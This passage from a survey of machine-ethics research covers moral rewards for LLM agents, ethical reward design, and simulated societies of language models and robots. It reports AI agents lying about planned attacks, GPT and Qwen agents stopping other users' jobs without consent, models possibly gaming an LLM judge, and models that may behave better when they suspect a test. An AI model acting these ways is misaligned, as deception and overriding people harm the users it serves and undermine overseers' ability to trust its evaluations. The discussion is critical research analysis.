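In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied similar rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model with about two billion adjustable parameters. They chose a small model because many agents that run on people's own devices will probably use one. The prompt showed the payoffs from the worked example and the previous moves, but labelled the options "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model could not simply reproduce text about the game from its training data. The model trained for 1,000 episodes against either TIT FOR TAT or a second model that was also learning. It now lost 3 points for a betrayal and 6 for any answer other than the two permitted labels.

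The model learned to defect against TIT FOR TAT when it was trained on its own payoffs. This selfishness was short-sighted, because steady cooperation earns 3 points a round against that opponent, while steady defection soon earns only 1. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the deontological reward, the model almost never betrayed a cooperator, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, although the norm did not require this.

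A fourth reward combined the model's own payoff with the deontological penalty. After the other player has cooperated, defecting gains 1 point but incurs a 3-point penalty, so cooperating is better. After the other player has defected, defecting gains 1 point with no penalty. TIT FOR TAT is therefore the best policy for the coming round. The trained model avoided betraying cooperators and defected about half the time overall. This looks like the most useful of the four rewards for a machine that has to work among strangers, because it does not reward the model for letting others exploit it.

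Tennant and colleagues tested whether models could unlearn selfishness by rewarding them for their own payoffs for 500 episodes and then switching to a moral reward for another 500. The models became less selfish but did not cooperate as much as those trained on moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, however, the two groups played much alike.

The tests used the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games, with the options relabelled "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. They measured performance by *moral regret*, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. The deontological models had very little regret in any game. They still almost never betrayed an opponent that had cooperated, and they usually defected after the opponent defected.

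The utilitarian models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs. This hurt their performance most in a game called Defective Coordination, where players must defect to reach the highest total. The models had evidently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, which amounted to the same thing in the training game. They lacked the main part of utilitarianism because they couldn't recognise when their usual behaviour did harm.

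Even the deontological result needs some caution. Swapping the meanings of the two training labels changed the models' behaviour, so part of what they had learned was tied to the words "action1" and "action2". The models also tended to repeat their usual choices in unrelated prompts that used these labels without any payoffs. In the main test, the cooperative option had the lower number, as in training, so that test alone cannot rule out a habit of choosing the lower-numbered option.

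*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains OpenAI's GPT-4o on example choices instead of rewards. The choices are calculated from either a "rational" or a "moral" formula. Even a small set of examples substantially changed how the model played, but its stated beliefs sometimes did not match its moves.

*MoralReason* (2025) rewards a model for making the choices a given ethical theory prescribes and for using words typical of that theory's reasoning. A model can presumably earn the second reward by using the vocabulary of duty without reasoning from it. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds directly on the method of Tennant and colleagues but drops the reward for moral actions. Instead, another language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, and half of that score is added to the game payoff. This judge assesses whether the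 reasoning is sound, consistent with deontology and matched by the action, and it also looks for attempts to game the score. Nobody has checked the judge against human moral judgements, so the training could teach a model to write what the judge scores highly.

### Rewards that come with a guarantee

All of these experiments set the rewards first and then observed what the agents learned. A group in Barcelona works in the opposite direction, calculating how large a reward has to be before unethical behaviour stops paying. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, represent a moral value by a set of norms, each with a penalty for breaking it, and a function that scores how praiseworthy each action is. An agent's reward then has three parts:

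R = R₀ + R_N + R_E.

R₀ is what the agent earns from its own goals, R_N is zero or a penalty for breaking a norm, and R_E is zero or a bonus for a praiseworthy action. A policy is "ethically aligned" if it never incurs a penalty and collects as much of the bonus as possible. A *sequential moral dilemma* is a game with many steps in which ethically aligned policies exist, but self-interested agents can reach a Nash equilibrium that is not ethically aligned. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

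Their example is the public civility game. Two agents walk along a street in which a piece of garbage blocks one agent's way. That agent can throw it aside at once and perhaps hit the other, wait until the other is out of range, or carry it to a wastebasket. It loses a point for each time step before its goal and 3 points if the garbage hits it, and it earns 20 on arrival. Before any moral reward, the policies have these average values, with later rewards discounted:

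| | R is ethical | R is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| **L is ethical** | L 5.30, R 5.30 | L 4.37, R 6.38 |
| **L is unethical** | L 6.38, R 4.37 | L 5.45, R 5.45 |

Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents do slightly better when both behave badly (5.45) than when both behave well (5.30). The reasons for civility are clean streets and the value of civility itself. These numbers include neither, so appealing to the agents' long-term interest would not solve the problem.

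The theorem gives a condition under which moral rewards do solve it. If an agent following an unethical policy could always earn more by switching to some ethical policy, given what the others are doing, then no unethical policy can be part of an equilibrium. A finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium, so it must have an ethical one. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium. A stricter test is more useful because a designer can calculate it. An agent's best ethical policy, when the others' behaviour is least favourable to it, must earn more than any unethical policy does under the most favourable conditions. In the civility game, the moral rewards have to outweigh a difference of 6.38 − 4.37, or about 2 points. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both the penalty for throwing garbage at someone and the bonus for using the wastebasket at 10.

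They trained the agents by Q-learning for 3,000 episodes, tested them for 1,000, and repeated this 300 times for each type of reward.

| Reward | Time steps to goal | Someone gets hurt | Garbage left at the side | Garbage in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own goals only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Own goals and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Own goals, penalty and bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

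The penalty alone ended the violence and accounted for nearly all the extra time. Adding the bonus also made the street clean and lengthened each trip by another 0.03 steps on average.

The guarantee holds only if an ethical policy is possible and the agents reach an equilibrium. The theorem does not ensure that they will reach one, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues inferred that their agents had because the learning curves levelled off at the highest possible rewards. Checking the inequality also becomes computationally demanding as games grow.

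The stricter test also has a gap. The definitions allow policies that choose actions at random. A policy that throws garbage at someone one time in a million counts as unethical but earns almost the same reward as an ethical one. Under favourable conditions it will earn more than the ethical policy does under the worst conditions, so the inequality fails. The test is sound only if agents choose one fixed action in each situation, as the trained agents here did.

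The theorem also does not guarantee that the designer's norms are morally right. If they omit an important duty, it ensures only that agents will follow the incomplete norms. According to Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, all the studies they found that used the civility game came from this one team, so the game has not served as a common test for rival methods.

### Finding the smallest sufficient reward

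Later work by the group keeps the moral reward separate from the personal reward R₀ at first, then searches for a weight *w* to combine them as R₀ + *w* × (moral reward). Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments*, applied this method to a game in which agents gather apples, and the agents learned to offset the inequality between them by helping each other. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, say that the formal guarantees for this kind of method rest on strict assumptions, including that agents see the whole environment and that their learning reaches the optimum. They gave up those guarantees to handle a much larger version of the game, with more than 10⁶⁴ possible states.

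Five agents each need 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple successfully 85% of the time and inefficient ones only 15%, so the inefficient agents cannot survive without help. An agent that donates an apple to a shared box loses 1 point of personal reward, but earns 0.7 points of moral reward if it already has enough to survive. It loses 1 point of moral reward if it takes from the box when it doesn't need to. Because the bonus is smaller than the penalty, an agent cannot profit by donating an apple and taking it back.

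The method first trains agents that always put the moral reward before their own. It then searches for the lowest weight on the moral reward that leads ordinary learners to behave about as ethically, halving the range at each step. The weight w must be above 1.43, because donating is worthwhile only if 0.7 × w exceeds 1. The search found a weight of 1.72 when four of the five agents were efficient and 2.5 when only two were. Weights of 5 or more reduced what agents achieved for themselves and made them barely more ethical.

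These weights raised the share of episodes in which all five agents survived from 66% to 98% when four agents were efficient, and from 10% to 100% when two were. But each environment took seven training runs to design, and every agent in it learned from the same moral reward. An agent from another manufacturer, trained only on its own payoffs, would have no reason to donate and could take from the box without penalty.

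*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) also has agents share a harvest, but draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. Its agents halved inequality in well-being, from 0.20 to 0.10 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality. The worst-off agents also did better. Their societies were slightly more robust, scoring 48.19 against 47.36, but that difference is too small to matter much.

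The most recent work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), shows how to build an environment in which a single agent is sure to learn behaviour that respects several moral values in a given order of priority. In its demonstration, a simulated vehicle has to balance safety, comfort and reaching its destination, and it behaves differently when the order changes.

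In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (2026), Rosen plans to extend ordered priorities to teams, with the task always ranked below the safety constraints. The project builds on *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow a ranking of moral priorities over a series of decisions. Rosen's agents cooperate by design, so the plan does not cover a selfish partner like the one that exploited most of the moral agents in Tennant and colleagues' experiments.

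## Societies of language models given moral principles

In the simulations described so far, researchers had to turn each theory into a formula, a rule or a reward before an agent could follow it. They can give a language model the theory in words. For instance, they might write a prompt telling an agent to care about its family but not about strangers, and the model applies this to a hunt or a request for food. The prompt encodes the theory in a paragraph of English that anyone can read, and it applies to situations that nobody listed in advance.

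The model already has values, which makes the effect of a moral prompt hard to isolate. Its developer trained it on a vast amount of human writing, and then usually trained it further to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. An agent that shares its food may be following the prompt, or the same model might have shared without it. Tennant and colleagues, who trained with moral rewards, also started from a model with existing habits. To separate the two influences, researchers have to run the same society with and without the moral instruction, preferably with several models.

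### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues built an early society of this kind, called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

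If the stock is *h* and the total catch is *x*, the stock recovers fully when 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the agents can safely take up to half of it. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 each. Five agents that keep to this limit catch 120 tons each over the year, while five that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each. Even selfish agents therefore catch more by limiting themselves, provided that the others do too. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds on a common pasture and the other with factory owners who pollute a river.

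The instructions explained these rules and avoided nudging the agents towards greed or cooperation. Each model had 15 runs, five for each version.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
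| Eight others | 0 | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

Poor reasoning probably explains more of these failures than greed does. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, none picked a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, and scores on this test correlated closely with how long the model's societies survived. Without conversation, the better models overused the resource by 22% more. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the survival rates are now mainly of historical interest.

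The GPT-4o societies were also fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four agents settle for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain nearly halved. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

The experiment closest to moral theory tested universalisation, the popular form of Kant's test, "What if everybody did that?" Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this sentence, societies survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units.

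The amount in that sentence was the sustainable limit, which most of the models had been unable to work out. An agent that wanted only to keep fishing, and had no interest in morality, could have used it just as well. In Lasquety-Reyes's version of the test, the agent imagines what would happen if everyone did the same, but here the researchers did that and gave the agents the answer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same sentence as its universalisation prompt, so repeating the experiment in that form cannot show whether agents respond to the moral principle or only to the limit. Adding two conditions could show this, one that gives agents the limit without mentioning everyone and one that asks what would happen if everyone did the same without giving the limit.

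### Moral stories around selfish games

Apart from the selfish newcomer and the universalisation prompt, GovSim did not alter the agents' values. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested whether a moral setting changes what models do when acting morally lowers their payoff. Their simulation, MoralSim, uses two social dilemmas, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a pool that grows and is then split equally. Each unit contributed benefits the group but returns less than one unit to the contributor.

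Each game has a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival AI companies can violate users' privacy, and in the third, rival manufacturers can use a cheaper process that harms the environment. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies compete for each month's new users. With 100 potential users, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, the violator gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal cuts the number of new users to 60, and each company gets 30.

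The prompts set no goal, so any concern for privacy or profit has to come from the model or the story. Nine models played against an opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected, with and without a rule that ended the game if the model's earnings fell too low. That makes 32 combinations, each run with five seeds. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money it contributed.

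| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-preview | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| Deepseek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Deepseek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral story made every model more cooperative, but the increase ranged from 8 to 48 percentage points. The encoding of a moral principle therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt, and a designer who tests a moral prompt on one model learns little about how another will respond to it.

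Backmann and colleagues also report that payoffs fell as morality rose. This follows from their payoff measure, which compares each move with the best and worst replies to the opponent's move in that round, and so can't capture the benefit of mutual cooperation. In both games the selfish move is always the best reply, so each model's morality and payoff scores add up to roughly 100%.

The morality score is also debatable, because it penalizes a model for retaliating against a defector. A model that played TIT FOR TAT would cooperate with the cooperator and soon stop cooperating with the defector, so it would score only a little over 50% in a long game. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, whose moves depended more on its opponent than on any other factor, may have lost points in this way. Whether retaliation should lower the score depends on the story. A partner's breach of contract may excuse a breach in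 return, but a rival's pollution doesn't excuse polluting the same river. Yet most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story, where the victims were outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two.

### Four moral types among hunter-gatherers

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulate prehistoric life with language models that, unlike those in MoralSim, are told what kind of moral agent to be. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral type. All agents want to survive and reproduce, but they differ in whom they care about. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern for others, and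 universal agents about everyone.

Each run began with two agents of each type, all using GPT-5-mini. A type counted as surviving if it had any members left at step 80, so several types could survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
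| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs. They lacked partners, and when food was scarce they sometimes attacked each other because they saw each other as the most likely threat. The egoists in Sugarscape behaved similarly, but the agents here decided to kill by reasoning about one another.

The more detailed conclusions rest on very few runs. Zhou and colleagues argue that judging other agents' characters takes effort, and that universal agents, who help everyone anyway, do best when such judgements are hard. They cite the setting with less time to talk as an example, but reciprocal agents survived more often there. They also say that reciprocal agents suffered when types were hidden, because they mistook cooperators for egoists. Reciprocal agents may have made that mistake in individual encounters, but they survived in half of the runs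 with hidden types and in only a quarter of the baseline runs, where types were visible. The universal agents' four survivals in four runs could be luck, since a type with an even chance of surviving each run would manage that one time in 16.

The study shows that a short description can produce recognisable characters, since a second model, GPT-5, identified the agents' types from their behaviour with 89% accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues wanted to explain human evolution, and their types differ in whom an agent cares about, not in whether it follows duties, virtues or consequences. Survival is also a poor guide to which type is right, the same problem that made Danielson's tournaments hard to interpret. In the baseline, the kin-focused agents did best partly by taking help from the universal ones and spending the surplus on their own children.

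Partiality can also emerge when nobody assigns it as a moral type. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 agents a module for judging each other's conduct and placed 12 of them in two families of six. When all agents had similar skills, only 6.9% of work proposals went from one family to the other, compared with about 24% expected if agents chose partners at random.

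### Lies in a sustainability game

Language also lets agents make and break promises. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a network where each had about five neighbours. Agents could build clean industry, dirty industry and military forces, and could attack one neighbour per turn. An agent with 8 units of force that attacked one with 5 kept 3 and could seize up to 3 units of industry. Dirty industry and excess force used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers deceived the agents by telling them that clean industry could restore the biosphere, which the program did not allow.

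In the main experiments, agents could announce whether they would attack next, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and counted every mismatch as a lie. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. Most of the lies were empty threats or attacks on a different neighbour from the one announced. At most about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

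"Lie" is too strong a word for some of these. An agent may call off an attack because its target has armed itself, and the count includes such changes of plan as well as deceit. The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception, since agents presumably change their plans under both conditions. The low figure for broken peace promises is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents promised peace.

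Survival rates and the share of the biosphere left at the end were both higher when agents were allowed to lie. Among agents that could not see their neighbours' record of honesty, survival rose from 26% to 40% and the remaining biosphere from 40% to 46%. Among agents that could see it, survival rose from 32% to 47% and the remaining biosphere from 54% to 61%. A utilitarian who judged the society by these numbers would have a reason to allow lying, while a Kantian would object to it whatever the numbers were. The simulation can't settle that disagreement, because anyone who judges the society by its outcomes has already sided with the utilitarian.

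The study's own results contradict a main claim in its summary, that giving agents information about the state of the biosphere reduces its depletion. In the experiment that tested this, with five runs per condition, 57% of a large biosphere survived when agents could see how much was left, compared with 73% when they could not. Agents apparently became less careful once they knew there was plenty.

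### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 used stronger models and tasks closer to office work. They are directly relevant to Nallur and Collier's warning that machines can produce an unacceptable result together even when each one acts acceptably.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant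 treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, and so gave up more lives. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would behave on the other.

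Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Each programmer on a team had one module to write. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had to support its labels with quotations, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced them. In the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

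A programmer agent that finishes its module and leaves the rest alone has done what the manager asked, which is hard to call a vice. An agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disapproved would be dangerous in other ways. Better individual morals may therefore not be the remedy. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

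Those nine agents shared a goal, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, usually 20 times each, and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator acting for all the users. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Teams reached 30% when their agents could send messages and 7% when they couldn't.

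Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would reward agents for overriding people.

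Other failures had more to do with unread messages than with values. In one setting, assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed team runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases, blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

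The coordinator is a demanding standard because it sees every request and doesn't compete with other agents. Companies and private users will not always agree to share a coordinator, but separate agents do not necessarily do worse. In a simulated clinic where callers' agents competed for urgent appointments, three plain instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

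### A city for testing AI

If faults appear only in groups, one response is to build a much larger group to test in. Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *CERN for AI*, propose a simulated city whose inhabitants are language models. The name refers to the European particle physics laboratory. The city would have several parts:

- A simulation engine, of the kind that runs video games, would supply streets, buildings and physics in virtual reality.
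- The citizens would have personalities based on the "Big Five" traits of psychology, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and would choose their own activities and company.
- Computer vision would let them perceive their surroundings.
- Game theory and reinforcement learning would shape their decisions.

Developers would put a new model into the city, watch for harmful behaviour and correct it before release. Models that had already proved trustworthy would teach and control the new ones.

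Bojić and colleagues offer a theoretical framework and have not built the city. They acknowledge that real social life is unpredictable, that faults become harder to trace as the number of agents grows, and that rewards can accidentally reinforce the wrong values. They say much less about how to judge the results. The city needs an outcome measure as much as Sugarscape does, and a program cannot calculate "human values". The plan also needs an independent way to establish which models are trustworthy enough to supervise the rest. Mutual review failed in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, which is a reason to doubt that supervision by other models would be enough.

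The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or 46 million per scenario. Repeating a single scenario 500 times, as Kremer-Herman's group did with its Sugarscape societies, would take about 23 billion. The largest Opus 5 team had 52 agents, and simulating a city would take many more.

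### Wording, familiar games and pretence

Even an inexpensive, well-run simulated city would have to account for how its agents respond to wording. In GovSim, the fishery, pasture and river scenarios follow the same mathematics and differ only in their descriptions, yet the models managed the fishery best. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fish are simpler to reason about because the other scenarios involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

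Rewording has had only small effects in tests so far. Backmann and colleagues rewrote each of two set-ups in three ways and tested them on two models, and morality scores moved by an average of 1.8 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote their prompts, agents' moral types became only 2 or 3 points harder to recognise. Neither test measured whether new wording changes what happens to a whole society.

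Adding information can drastically change how a society of agents behaves. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a tip about the route. When one extra sentence warned that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

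Copies of one model that receive the same warning tend to reach the same conclusion, which is harmful when the best outcome requires them to differ. Giving them different prompts can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent's prompt contained a different number, 6.00 when the prompts contained no number, and 5.12 when all nine contained the same one. Copies of one model that are given the same moral theory therefore share other tendencies too, and some of their failures as a society may come from that similarity rather than from the theory.

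A model may also recognise a familiar game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the tragedy of the commons, and reproduce the textbook answer. Bhandary and colleagues say that what their model had learned about game theory is one possible reason its agents so rarely broke promises of peace. Tennant and colleagues hid the game's name, but this helps only partly because a model can still recognise the table of payoffs. A better check is to alter the game so that the textbook answer is wrong and see whether the agents still give it.

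The hardest problem is that an agent may act differently if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that every target is simulated, but a mistake in the set-up connects it to real computers. If the model breaks into them, the developer cannot tell whether it would have held back had it believed they were real. The model would also have had a reason to dismiss signs that the computers were real, because it had been told they were not.

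A simulated society could make a model look either worse or better than it would be in real use. A MoralSim prompt tells the model at the start that it is John, the head of a technology company, and a model that then violates users' privacy may be playing a ruthless executive. A model that suspects a moral test may behave better than it would at work. GovSim and MoralSim recorded what the agents did but not whether they took the situation to be real. More realistic surroundings, like those of the proposed city, would make a test harder to spot, but they might also teach a model that a convincing street can be fake. That would be dangerous for a model that will later steer a car or a robot, whether or not its rules are in plain words.

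## Ethical rules tried on laboratory and care robots

Researchers have tried ethical rules on physical robots much less often than in software. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, knew of only two groups that had put moral principles into a physical robot: their own, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and that of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. The Bristol experiments used two or three robots in a small arena, and robots also stood in for the humans in danger.

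The Bristol robot repeatedly simulates its own surroundings to choose its next move, whereas researchers in the Sugarscape studies ran a simulated society and examined the results afterwards.

### One decision, twice a second

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call this simulator a "consequence engine". They explain it with the example of a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and rates the danger to the robot and to the person separately, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two ratings, as a utilitarian would calculate it.

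| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under its ethical rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here it goes right and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

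A utilitarian robot would do the same, because 8 is the lowest total. But if the collision rated 6 for each of them, the total would be 12, and the utilitarian robot would let her fall. The Bristol rule would still send the robot into her path. The rule ignores the robot's own safety whenever its choice affects a human, so the robot would accept its own destruction to reduce her danger from 4 to 3. It is an extreme altruist, like the Sugarscape agents with a selfishness factor of zero. Most societies of those agents died out, but they had only each other to serve, whereas a robot's owner can replace it.

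For the physical version, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was an imaginary square with sides of 60 centimetres. Every half second, the system went through these steps:

1. Overhead cameras supplied the position and heading of every robot.
2. The program took about 30 places the ethical robot could drive to, spread over a grid around the hole and the robot's goal.
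3. It simulated the next ten seconds for each destination, assuming that the "human" would continue in a straight line.
4. It scored the destinations. Those nearer the goal scored better, and those that led into the hole scored worse. If the simulation showed the human in danger, a stronger term favoured destinations near the human.
5. The robot set off for the best destination, and the program started again without keeping anything from the previous round.

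The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate up to 30 actions of ten seconds each in half a second. This was too much computation for the e-puck's own computer, so the engine ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi.

### One person in danger, then two

On its own, the robot always steered around the hole. In the second trial, a "human" robot that could not detect the hole drove straight towards it. The ethical robot left its route and cut across the "human" robot's path, triggering that robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

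In the third trial, two humans were at equal distances from the hole. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper (Winfield, 2014), the robot saved neither human in 14 of the 33 runs, one in 16 and both in three. It saved at least one in 58% of runs, although it always had time to save one.

The robot failed because it kept changing direction. The two humans were in nearly equal danger, so a small shift in anyone's position could change which rescue scored higher. Since the robot made each decision without regard to the one before, it would start towards one human, turn towards the other and reach neither in time. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one human first. In the three double rescues, the first rescue was quick enough to leave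 time for the second.

No plausible ethical theory recommends saving nobody here. A utilitarian, a deontologist who accepts a duty to rescue and a virtue ethicist who admires courage would all approve of saving either one. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. It is reasonable to leave the choice of whom to save to ethicists, but either choice requires the robot to finish a rescue once it has started, and an engineer could have added that rule without taking a side.

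The team did not first simulate a society of such robots, and a typical simulation might not have shown this fault. In Sugarscape, an agent completes its move before any agent recalculates, so it cannot waste time by turning back halfway. But simulating several rescuers together could have revealed a different problem. The robot predicts that everyone else will keep going straight, so two ethical robots would probably mispredict each other and might both rush to the same person.

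### Asimov's laws as arithmetic

Winfield chose this theory partly for convenience. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield points out that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duty or virtue ethics. Even so, the next experiments encoded a list of duties, the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

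Vanderelst and Winfield used two humanoid NAO robots, each about 60 centimetres tall, and two small tables, one designated as dangerous. The red robot played the human and walked at 3 centimetres per second, while the blue robot, the ethical one, walked at 8. About once a second, the blue robot inferred from the red robot's gaze which table the red robot was heading for. It then considered walking to either table or to one of three points on the red robot's path, excluding any point it could not reach in time.

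The program predicted where both robots would end up and converted their distance *d* from the dangerous table, in metres, into a safety score:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

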